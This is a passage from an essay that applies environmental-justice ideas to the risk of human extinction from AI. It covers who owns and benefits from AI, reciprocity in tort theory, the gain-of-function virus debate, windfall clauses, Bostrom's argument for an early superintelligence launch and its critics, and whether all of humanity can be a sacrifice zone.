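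Use is a crude measure of benefit, since it counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as an engineer who works with one all day. Ownership is far more concentrated than use. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation about 26 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Pension funds own some of Microsoft, so a retired teacher may have a small stake without knowing it. But according to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of US households hold close to nine-tenths of all the stock that households own. Revenue is a less reliable guide to who benefits than ownership is, because OpenAI has spent more than it earned and its investors have in effect been paying for part of what its users get.

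Most forecasts show rich countries gaining more from AI. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that AI could affect growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) thinks AI could eventually add around two percentage points to annual growth, and that Southeast Asia could gain close to $1 trillion over a decade. That averages roughly $140 per person per year across nearly 700 million people, though the gains won't be shared equally. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that without strong policies, AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries.

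Gains will be uneven within countries too. UNDP reports that the share of jobs exposed to AI is nearly twice as high for women as for men, and that women in South Asia are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, write that many of the minerals and much of the labor behind AI come from poorer countries, whose people may miss out on the benefits. They acknowledge that this is also true of other industries.

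There is also good evidence that many people who bear the risk share the benefits. Many chatbots have free versions, and people can benefit from AI without using it. UNDP's examples include a flood-forecasting system in northeast India that doubled the accuracy of predictions, and digital tools that reach about 39 million farmers in Vietnam. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which anyone can download for free. A drug developed through such work could eventually help patients who have never heard of AI.

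Technology has spread this way before, but slowly. In 1800 life expectancy was below 40 in most countries, according to an essay by the UNDP report's authors, and over the next century the industrial powers pulled far ahead. People in poor countries now live much longer than people anywhere did then. That is encouraging about technology in general, but the gains came too late for someone born in Bengal in 1850.

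People in poorer countries are hopeful about AI. In a UNDP survey of 21 countries, 70 percent of respondents in the less developed ones expected AI to improve productivity, compared with 64 percent overall, Gulf News reported. But the question was about productivity, and someone can expect AI to be useful without thinking it worth a chance of extinction.

### Two people and one risk

Laura lives in San Francisco and owns shares in a frontier developer. Esther is a tailor in rural Malawi, where the power often fails. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also found that countries like Malawi, whose main languages have little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

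Suppose both women face a 3 percent chance of dying in a human extinction caused by AI. Suppose we also score how good the rest of each woman's life would be, where zero means dying now. All these numbers are invented. Without advanced AI, Laura's score is 100 and Esther's is 60. If companies build advanced AI and nothing goes wrong, Laura's score rises to 120. Esther's rises to 61 if she gets little besides better flood warnings, or to 63 if she also gets reliable electricity and a good clinic.

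If a person's life scores V without advanced AI and W with it, and the chance of extinction is e, developing advanced AI is in that person's interest when (1 − e) × W is greater than V. The highest extinction risk worth taking for that person's own sake is therefore 1 − V/W.

| | Laura | Esther, small gains | Esther, larger gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without advanced AI | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Score with it, if nothing goes wrong | 120 | 61 | 63 |
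| Expected score at 3% risk | 116.4 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 16.7% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The project passes the disproportionate burden test because the risk is 3 percent for both Esther and Laura. It also passes an ordinary risk-benefit analysis, even with the small gains, because their combined score rises from 160 without advanced AI to about 175.6 with it. With those gains, however, it fails Hansson's condition because it leaves Esther worse off than she would have been without it. With the larger gains, Esther gains 1.1 points while Laura gains 16.4, which looks a lot like Hansson's society with two classes.

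The conclusion depends almost entirely on Esther's score if AI succeeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that AI might lengthen lives enormously. If so, her score of 63 could be far too low, and she might have more reason than Laura to accept the risk.

If Esther's gains are small, the gamble is bad for her because of that, not because she is poor. A well-paid translator in Munich whose job disappears may have a lower score with AI than without it, in which case no extinction risk is worth taking for her own sake. The people whom AI puts at risk without benefiting them are probably not the same groups that environmental agencies usually compare, though some overlap is likely.

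### Developers would die too

If AI caused human extinction, the people who run AI companies would die too, and so would their children. This seems to set them apart from a factory owner who lives upwind of the factory's pollution. Whether it excuses them depends on why imposing a risk is wrong.

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that liability for an accident should depend on whether the risk was reciprocal, meaning that the two sides exposed each other to roughly the same degree of danger. Drivers impose reciprocal risks on one another, as do owners of ordinary pets. A risk is nonreciprocal when it is greater than, and different in kind from, any risk the victim imposes in return. If two planes collide, a pilot owes the other compensation only if he or she was negligent. If a plane falls on a house, the pilot or owner owes compensation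 even if they were careful, because people in houses do nothing that endangers planes. Fletcher based this distinction on the principle that each person is entitled to as much safety from risk as everyone else can also have.

The pilot shares the danger too, and is more likely to die in a crash than anybody on the ground. The risk is still nonreciprocal because the people on the ground don't endanger the pilot. The same reasoning applies to AI. Frontier developers impose extinction risk on one another, so the risk may be reciprocal between them. Esther imposes no such risk on them, so the risk they impose on her is nonreciprocal even though they are exposed to it too. Paying customers are a harder case because their money helps fund the work, though each of them contributes very little.

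Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle because he finds no compelling moral reason behind it. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. These considerations would hardly help AI developers, because they could stop building, while Esther can't escape the risk by moving, and they expect to gain much more than she does.

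Fletcher would, however, excuse someone who could not have known of the danger, or who acted under compulsion, like a New York cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. Developers can't plead ignorance of a danger that some of them warn about in public. They might plead compulsion, on the grounds that a less careful rival would build the same thing if they stopped. The pressure is real, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 percent over five years without new safeguards. But a company that falls behind loses money and influence, which is far less than the driver stood to lose. Fletcher also thinks that even when an excuse makes it unfair to make someone pay, people hurt by a nonreciprocal risk keep their right to compensation, and might have priority in a public insurance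 scheme.

Sharing the danger could still make developers more careful. Saeri and colleagues note that the people best placed to reduce AI's risks are often not the ones most vulnerable to them, which they call a form of moral hazard. That problem is smaller when the risk is extinction, because developers can't leave the losses to somebody else, but it doesn't go away. In the example, Laura would want to stop a project with a 30 percent chance of extinction but would accept one with a 10 percent chance, which is about six times what Esther should accept. So even a well-informed, careful developer who was entirely selfish would take risks that are bad for Esther. The people in charge may also underestimate the danger, since those who think it is very high are less likely to take the job.

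Wenz expected rich people to get rid of toxic waste once they had to live beside it. Extinction risk already threatens them, yet their companies keep building AI. Perhaps this is because extinction risk, unlike toxic waste, doesn't smell or make people visibly ill. Also, a company that stopped alone would give up its profits and still face the danger from its competitors.

Hansson mentions that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks her own life or another person's to earn a fortune. AI developers do both at once, and sharing the risk does not justify imposing it on others. Similarly, a climber may attempt a deadly route for prize money, but he may not tie a sleeping stranger to his rope, even though he would share the danger.

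### Experiments with pandemic viruses

Scientists and ethicists have already argued about fairness in a case where a few researchers might endanger the whole world. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, did gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. They created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and published their methods in 2012. They hoped to help others spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, but critics feared that a modified virus would escape from a laboratory.

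Estimates of the danger varied even more than they do for AI. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic that would kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier calculated that, with his precautions, a pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of the experiments, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, published as *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

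Medical ethics rules protect people who take part in experiments, but these gain-of-function experiments had no human participants. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argued that the same principles should cover research that endangers the public. They relied on the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after the trials of Nazi doctors. It requires that an experiment promise benefits to society that no other method could provide, and that its risks be proportionate to those benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already used the code to ask whether safer research could serve the same purpose.

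That question applies well to AI. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody expects it to take over the world. If narrow systems like this could provide most of the medical benefits, those benefits would not justify building a superintelligence. Otherwise, the case for taking some risk would be stronger.

Selgelid applied Hansson's condition directly. He doubted that science and technology benefit everyone equitably, so he thought a strict reading might forbid risks that are good for nearly everybody. He suggested a graded version, in which a risk becomes more acceptable as the system becomes more equitable and benefits the people exposed more. This avoids an all-or-nothing verdict but sets no threshold for rejecting a risk. A developer could concede that AI's benefits are inequitably distributed and still claim that they are large enough to justify the risk.

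He also listed three ways the virus research could be unjust: if some people faced more of the risk than others, for example because their countries have weak health care; if people faced the risk but were unlikely to benefit; and if people were harmed without compensation. A pandemic leaves survivors, so all three can apply. In an extinction, everyone faces the same risk and there is nobody to compensate, so the second injustice is the only one an analyst could investigate and a government could address.

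This debate had some effect on policy. In 2017 the US health department adopted rules for funding such research that told reviewers to consider justice among other ethical values. Doing the same for AI would be harder. The government was paying for many of the experiments and could refuse to fund them, but private investors fund most frontier AI, and they have no comparable duty to consider whether people who bear the risk in countries like Malawi will benefit.

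### Sharing the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. If a company promised half of its annual profits above $1 trillion (a little under 1 percent of the world's economic output) and then earned $3 trillion, it would owe $1 trillion, or about $125 for every person on Earth. That money could make a real difference to Esther, though Laura would barely notice it.

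The promise counts in Esther's favor now only if she can rely on it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a large block of them. The nonprofit may do a lot of good with those shares, but the terms changed before any windfall arrived. It would be even harder to hold a company to its word if its AI systems had made it more powerful than most governments.

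UNDP wants countries to cooperate on standards, safety and open models so that AI becomes a shared public good. Open models are probably the fastest way to get AI to people who can't pay for it. But they also get it to terrorists, and a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. For the most capable systems, sharing the benefits this way could raise the risk of catastrophe.

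A more basic problem is that compensation after a catastrophe may be impossible. Fletcher calls compensation a "surrogate" for security, something victims get because they did not have the safety they were entitled to. The owner of a crashed plane can pay the injured and the families of the dead, but human extinction would leave no families, courts or company. A developer could promise unlimited damages for causing it and never have to pay, because nobody would be left to collect. Even a survivable catastrophe could easily do more damage than any company could pay for.

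The alternative is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $100,000 per life, compensation for a 3 percent chance of death would be $3,000 per person, or $24 trillion for eight billion people, about a fifth of the world's annual output. US agencies use values above $10 million per life when they assess regulations, which would raise the total to at least 20 times the world's annual output. No company could pay that, but perhaps a company that can't cover the cost of a risk shouldn't impose it.

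Wenz would object to the payments anyway. He rejected the idea of paying poor communities to accept toxic waste, partly because people with little money would agree to dangers that rich people could refuse. He also pointed out that a child dying of cancer gets little benefit from the town's new swimming pool. Extinction risk can't be concentrated on the people who would accept it for the least money, so his first objection matters less here. The point about the swimming pool matters more, because extinction would kill everyone who had been paid.

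Esther could benefit more from a safer project than from a share of the profits. If she gets only the small gains and no payment, cutting the chance of extinction from 3 to 1 percent would raise her expected score from 59.2 to 60.4, just above the 60 she would have had without advanced AI.

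## The argument that the worst off gain most from taking the risk

Environmental justice usually calls for extra protection for people who are poor, old or ill, because new hazards tend to harm them more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion about AI. He argues that these people have the most reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, and to accept it soon, because they have less to lose and superintelligence might cure what is killing them.

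Bostrom is best known for warning about extinction, and his earlier work gave great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In this paper he counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for another paper.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A person playing Russian roulette can put the gun down and be safe, but the heart patient will probably die within months without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse aging.

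Suppose people have L0 years left on average without superintelligence, and L1 years with it if they survive its launch. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, life expectancy with it is (1 − p)L1. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if p is below 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L1, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), and the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that L1 was 60, the limit would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life afterward were also twice as good.

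These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Developers can also delay the launch, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In one version of his model, researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, life becomes twice as good after launch, and discounting and risk aversion are moderate. Under these assumptions, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if the risk starts at 5 percent, wait about a year if it starts at 20 percent, and wait about eight years if it starts at 50 percent.

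His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then perhaps pause for months or a few years to test the real system before deploying it. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want to hurry

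Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formulas for three people. The last column assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent, that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and that success gives everyone 1,400 years of life.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Best time to wait for 1,400 years |
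|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 9 years |
| 60 | 25% | 13 years |

Someone with 10 years left risks only those 10 years, and could easily die during a long pause. Someone with 60 years left has more to lose and is more likely to survive the wait. In the simplest version of the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are a person's yearly chances of dying without and with superintelligence, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. That threshold is 48 percent for the person with 10 years left and 13 percent for the person with 60.

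Poverty matters in a similar way. Suppose a rich person and a poor person both have 40 years left and would have 60 with superintelligence. If the rich person's life would become 20 percent better and the poor person's three times as good, the highest risk worth taking is 44 percent for the rich person and 78 percent for the poor person. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

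Prioritarians should therefore favor an earlier launch than people who add up everyone's gains and losses equally. Take a man of 75 with 10 years left and a woman of 25 with 60 years left, and suppose superintelligence would give each of them 20 more. At a 40 percent risk of extinction, his expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 18, while hers falls from 60 to 48. Together they lose four expected years, so the launch looks like a mistake. If his years count double because he is worse off, his gain is worth 16 and her loss 12, and the launch looks worthwhile. This weighting raises the highest acceptable risk for the pair from 36 to 43 percent.

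### Is an old person worse off than a young one?

The man has fewer years left, but he has already lived 75, and without superintelligence both he and the woman would die at 85. Bostrom considers four ways of judging how fortunate a lifespan is, and they lead to different conclusions.

| What makes someone better off | Worse off of the two | Effect on a prioritarian's launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | The man | Earlier |
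| More years already lived | The woman | Pushed later |
| A longer life in total | Neither | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A life that reaches about 70 | The woman | Much later |

He rejects counting the years someone has already lived. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die of a genetic disease at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50, their claims to the drug seem about equally strong, even though the older one has already lived twice as long.

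The last view in the table, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. The man's cup is already full, so he has little to gain or lose. The woman could lose 45 years that count, and the years after 85 that she could gain from superintelligence would hardly count. On this view, almost no risk would be worth taking for her sake unless life also became much better.

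Bostrom thinks the "full cup" idea seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might remove. Even so, many old people want to keep living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

This is good evidence that life after 70 is valuable to the people living it. It is weaker evidence against the related "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that someone who dies young has missed a fair share of life. A person can hold that view and still agree that the man's remaining years matter a great deal to him.

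Prioritarians also have to decide when to measure who is worse off. Bostrom gives priority to people who are badly off before the launch. But if the launch failed, the worst-off people would be those it killed youngest. We could score each possible outcome by the square root of a person's total lifespan, so that a year adds more to a short life than to a long one. The highest acceptable risk for the man and the woman would then fall from 36 to 30 percent. This illustrative calculation is not Bostrom's, but it shows that prioritarianism can also favor caution.

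### Poor countries have young populations

Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries are younger on average, and so might have more years left to lose. He replies that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The difference in average remaining years is much smaller, but he says people in the richest countries still have more.

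That looks wrong for at least some countries. By United Nations estimates, half of Malawi's people are under about 18 and life expectancy there is about 67, so a typical person can expect at least 49 more years. In Japan, the median age is about 49 and life expectancy is about 85, so a typical person can expect about 36 more years. Counting only years of life, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 29 percent for the typical Malawian and up to 36 percent for the typical Japanese person.

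The rest of his argument about poverty does not depend on this comparison. Within a country, poor people tend to die sooner than rich people of the same age. A typical Malawian's life could also improve far more than a typical Japanese person's, but only if the gains reach Malawi.

### Who gets the extra years

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone receives the benefits of a successful launch. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country or people who take part in the launch might gain more than others, but says such questions are outside his paper's scope. How the benefits are distributed matters a great deal to his claim about the worst off, given how unevenly people use and own AI today.

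Suppose a person with 40 years left has only a 25 percent chance of getting the treatment that adds 20 years. After a successful launch, she can expect to live another 40 + (0.25 × 20) = 45 years, compared with 60 if she were certain to get the treatment. The highest risk of extinction worth taking for her is then 1 − 40/45, or 11 percent, instead of 33 percent. She still faces the full risk whether or not she would get the treatment.

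Unequal access to the treatment can reverse the argument's conclusion, so that the rich should accept more risk than the poor. Suppose a rich person has 40 years left and is certain to get the treatment, while a poor person has 30 years left. The poor person should accept more risk than the rich one only if her chance of getting the treatment is above 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent. This threshold is the same however many years the treatment adds, as long as it adds the same number for both.

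Delays in access could hurt the people who need treatment soonest. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but most patients in sub-Saharan Africa waited more than a decade for them. In the next table, a hypothetical treatment adds 20 years of life for anyone still alive when it arrives. Each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant until then, as in Bostrom's model.

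| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if treatment arrives at once | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 31% | 9% |
| 40 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| 60 | 25% | 21% | 17% |

With a delay of 15 years, the person with the least time left still has slightly more reason than anyone else to take the risk. If the delay is 30 years, that person has the least reason, because he or she will almost certainly die before the treatment comes.

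Unequal access matters much less if the gains are as large as Bostrom thinks possible. For a person with 40 years left and a 25 percent chance of living 1,400 years, the limit on acceptable risk is still 89 percent. Someone who expects gains of that size can accept the points above about unequal access and still want an early launch.

Average life expectancy can also rise when the outcome is terrible, if the survivors live long enough. Bostrom notes that his risk of extinction could be read more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so it would pass a test based on life expectancy. As one reader of the paper objected, most people would find this appalling. A prioritarian should too, since nearly everyone would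 die so that a few could live for centuries.

The claim that the poor would gain most from superintelligence resembles a familiar defense of polluting plants, that a poor town needs the jobs. Both arguments use people's poverty as a reason to expose them to danger, and both fail if the benefits go to somebody else. A plant's well-paid jobs may go to commuters, just as a tailor in Malawi may never see a rejuvenation clinic. But the cases differ in three important ways. A company can often fit a filter and keep the jobs, while nobody yet knows how to remove the danger from superintelligence and keep the cures. Refusing the plant also leaves a town much safer than refusing superintelligence would leave an 80-year-old, because unemployment is not usually fatal and aging always is. Finally, a town that accepts a plant mostly endangers itself, but the 80-year-old's gamble would endanger every child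 on Earth. This comparison is an inference, not one that Bostrom makes.

### How much risk a cautious planner would take

The calculations so far count every extra year equally, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. But Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He therefore also uses a curve, based on health economics research, on which each extra year adds less value than the one before. This curve lowers the simple rule's limits from 97 to 93 percent and from 33 to 26 percent.

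Economists who look at income instead of lifespan can get far lower limits. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner choosing for humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it grows by 30 percent a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately if it does not. The planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The planner's choice depends almost entirely on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

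| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest extinction risk the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The drop between 1 and 1.5 is steep because well-being has a ceiling when θ is above one. At 1.5, the value of consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is 2 × (1 − 1/√C). This can never exceed 2, and someone who consumes 100 times the minimum is at 1.8. However rich AI made that person, it could add less than 0.2, while extinction would take away nearly everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above one because most empirical estimates are in that range.

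Their very low limits also depend on how much people consume at the start. The results in the table correspond to starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. If a person can survive on $300 a year, that would be about $14 million a year, far more than an average person consumes. With θ at 1.5 and the rest of the model unchanged, someone who starts at 100 times the minimum would accept a risk of about 6 percent, and someone who starts at five times the minimum would accept 29 percent.

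These recalculations support Bostrom's view that poor people have more to gain from the gamble, though they are not Growiec and Prettner's own. The limit again depends heavily on access. If the poorer person's consumption grew by only 5 percent a year after a successful takeover, the limit would fall from 29 percent to about 14 percent.

Longer lives could raise the limits again, because a person who already has plenty of money may care little about more of it but a great deal about not dying of cancer. The economist Charles Jones modeled both benefits in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom's summary, the risk worth taking in Jones's model depends strongly on how fast extra consumption loses value, and rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Much of the gap between Bostrom's 97 percent and Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent therefore comes from what each assumes superintelligence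 would provide.

Even a planner who would accept a large risk has reason to reduce it. With θ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if the only alternative was to go without advanced AI. The same planner would also give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. Poor people may likewise have reason to prefer a risky superintelligence to none, without having reason to accept a danger that the developer could have reduced.

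### What people actually want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis replaces people's preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think you were out of your mind rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. A defender of rapid development could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers that unacceptable paternalism when everyone could die. He also wants a solid majority of humanity to consent before anyone takes the risk.

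Häggström cites no survey, so his prediction is a guess, though probably a good one. People who refuse might doubt that anyone could keep them alive for 1,000 years. But many would also refuse because extinction, unlike ordinary surgery, would kill their children and end humanity. Growiec and Prettner similarly suggest that people may accept a greater risk of their own death than of human extinction, because others live on after an ordinary death.

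Bostrom thinks people's wishes for their relatives roughly cancel out, because an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person might prefer an earlier one for a grandparent's. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive now. He also cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation gives that concern no weight.

A simple extension shows how much such a concern could matter. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as V years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest risk worth taking becomes (L1 − L0) ÷ (L1 + V). If V is 100 and superintelligence would raise her remaining years from 40 (L0) to 60 (L1), her limit falls from 33 percent to 12.5 percent. If it would give her 1,400 years, the limit is still 91 percent. To refuse even a 1 percent risk in that case, she would have to value humanity's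 survival as much as about 135,000 years of her own life, which is not very much if she is thinking of everyone who might ever live.

Bostrom has replied to similar criticism in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation ignores people's wishes for their children and for the world to continue, and that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting perspective correct or complete. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He said that a preference for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis he had put off. On the surgery comparison, he said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis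 can inform the choice without settling who should make it.

These are fair replies to the charge that Bostrom recommends gambling with humanity, but they also limit what his paper can establish. If its perspective is only one part of ethics, the paper can show at most that poor and sick people's interest in longer, better lives is one reason for developing AI quickly. Häggström worries that readers will forget this qualification, and he blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations until later.

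Safer ways to lengthen life would weaken the case for speed. Bostrom acknowledges in his paper that effective anti-aging treatments could make a much later launch best, and a reply in the online discussion that appears to be his recommends progress in longevity medicine for that reason. Many poor people could live longer without a breakthrough, because they die of malaria, tuberculosis or complications of childbirth, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Suppose a woman has 30 years left and superintelligence would raise that to 50, so she could accept a risk of up to 40 percent. If existing medicine first gave her five more years without endangering anyone else, and superintelligence would still bring her only to 50, her limit would fall to 30 percent.

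## Whether all of humanity can be a sacrifice zone

People in a sacrifice zone such as Afton bear severe harm for other people's benefit, unlike the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison, who accepts a danger for his own. Some writers have extended the term to cover the whole planet. If they are right, extinction risk might count as an environmental injustice even though every group faces it equally. But a sacrifice zone seems to require people outside it, and human extinction would leave nobody outside.

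### From pastures to coalfields

Juskus recounts in *Sacrifice Zone* that by the early 1970s, ranchers and public land managers in states such as Colorado and Wyoming were fencing off "sacrifice areas" around pens and feeding places. Livestock trampled and overgrazed these areas, especially in very wet or dry periods, while the rest of the pasture stayed healthy. The purpose was conservation, and the people who chose the areas also had to live with the damage.

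In 1973 an oil embargo led the United States to look for energy at home, much of it coal under the West and the Great Plains. That December, a senior Interior Department lawyer said that the Northern Cheyenne of Montana would have to sacrifice their land and resources for the good of the rest of America, according to the archive summary of MPR's *Russell Means talks about his election campaign on the Pine Ridge Reservation* (1973). *Rehabilitation potential of western coal lands* (1974), the Environmental Studies Board's report to a Ford Foundation energy project, called places that mining would damage beyond repair "National Sacrifice Areas (Abandon the Spoils)". Juskus notes that the report gave no explanation.

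The comparison with grazing no longer worked, because people lived on the coal lands and somebody else was proposing to give up that land. Ranchers, environmentalists and Indigenous groups adopted the phrase to oppose the plan. In 1974 a journalist told Congress that the lost territory would be "sacrifices to our greed and the god of conspicuous consumption". The introduction to *On The Future of the Earth*, the published version of a 1980 speech by the Lakota activist Russell Means, accuses the government and energy companies of making the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Lakota, a "National Sacrifice Area".

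The meaning of "sacrifice zone" has widened over time. Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu (2024), in *From rationalized exploitation to supra sacrifice zones*, trace the term from coal to nuclear waste near Native American reservations, then to neighborhoods beside polluting plants, and more recently to labor exploitation and climate change. Novelty alone therefore doesn't make a use of the term wrong.

Boyd (2022) used the term "sacrifice zone" in *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment*, a report he wrote for the UN Human Rights Council as its Special Rapporteur on human rights and the environment. He instead traces the term to land that Cold War nuclear tests made uninhabitable. The coal report is probably the better starting point, since both of the other histories lead to it.

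Boyd lists sacrifice zones on every inhabited continent except Australia. In Kabwe, Zambia, where companies mined and smelted lead, 95 percent of children have elevated blood lead levels. "Cancer Alley", an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana, has more than 150 refineries and petrochemical plants and seven of the ten US census tracts with the highest cancer risk from air pollution. In 2020 the air in St. John the Baptist Parish, which includes Reserve and its neoprene factory, contained 8,000 times as much chloroprene as the EPA considers acceptable.

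### What makes a place a sacrifice zone

According to Juskus, people say "sacrifice zone" instead of "pollution hotspot" because it describes how a place got that way as well as where it is. Making electricity, plastic and weapons causes harm that has to go somewhere. Race, class and government decisions direct that harm into some places and keep others clean. He calls the clean places "green zones" or "abundance zones", and each kind of place exists because of the other.

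His account can be reconstructed in four parts. The table applies them to a clear case from Boyd's list and to extinction risk.

| Part | US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, 1946–1958 | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded place | Bikini and Enewetak atolls and nearby islands | Missing |
| Severe harm | Cancer, birth defects, psychological trauma | Death of everyone, but only with some probability |
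| People treated as expendable | Yes | Depends on what developers believe |
| A protected zone elsewhere that benefits | The US mainland | Missing |

A sacrifice zone can be large, as long as some people live outside it. Boyd's examples include Guadeloupe and Martinique, where 90 percent of people have the pesticide chlordecone in their blood. Two entire islands can be a sacrifice zone because the Europeans who ate the bananas grown there lived elsewhere. All of humanity can't be one because nobody lives elsewhere, so there is neither a boundary nor a protected zone.

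The requirement of severe harm is harder to meet than it looks, because people in Kabwe are already ill, while extinction is only a possibility. Cancer is also a matter of chance, but if a pollutant gives each of 10,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, there will probably be about ten cases. A 3 percent chance of extinction will probably kill nobody. A rancher who fences off an acre gives it up to protect the rest of his land. AI developers are more like a rancher who mortgages the whole ranch to buy a bigger one, since he could lose everything but isn't sacrificing one part of the ranch for another.

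Whether developers treat people as expendable is harder to judge. Boyd writes that the residents of sacrifice zones are "treated as disposable, their voices ignored". That description seems odd for a developer who, along with his children, would share the fate of the people he endangers, but treating people as expendable doesn't require contempt for them. It may be enough to accept their possible deaths in exchange for something one wants. A developer who thinks his system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and builds it to get rich, treats people as expendable in this sense. A developer who sincerely believes that a rival would otherwise build something more dangerous does not, because he is trying to lower the risk to the same people, though he may be wrong about the rival, which would be a different fault.

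Juskus treats cost shifting as the mechanism behind sacrifice zones, and it largely persists even when everyone shares the risk. With a population of eight billion, a 3 percent risk of human extinction means 240 million expected deaths. A frontier developer with 5,000 employees would account for 150 of them. Each employee faces the same risk as anyone else, but nearly all of the expected deaths are outside the company. If the developer saves money by skipping a year of safety tests, it keeps the savings while others bear almost all of the added risk, much as a factory shifts costs onto others by operating without a pollution filter.

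### "We are all in the sacrifice zone now"

The Canadian writer Naomi Klein provides the fullest precedent for extending the term to everyone. In *This Changes Everything*, Klein (2014) argues that an economy powered by coal, oil and gas has always needed sacrifice zones. These used to be poor, remote places whose residents had little political power, and people elsewhere could enjoy the energy without looking at the harm it caused.

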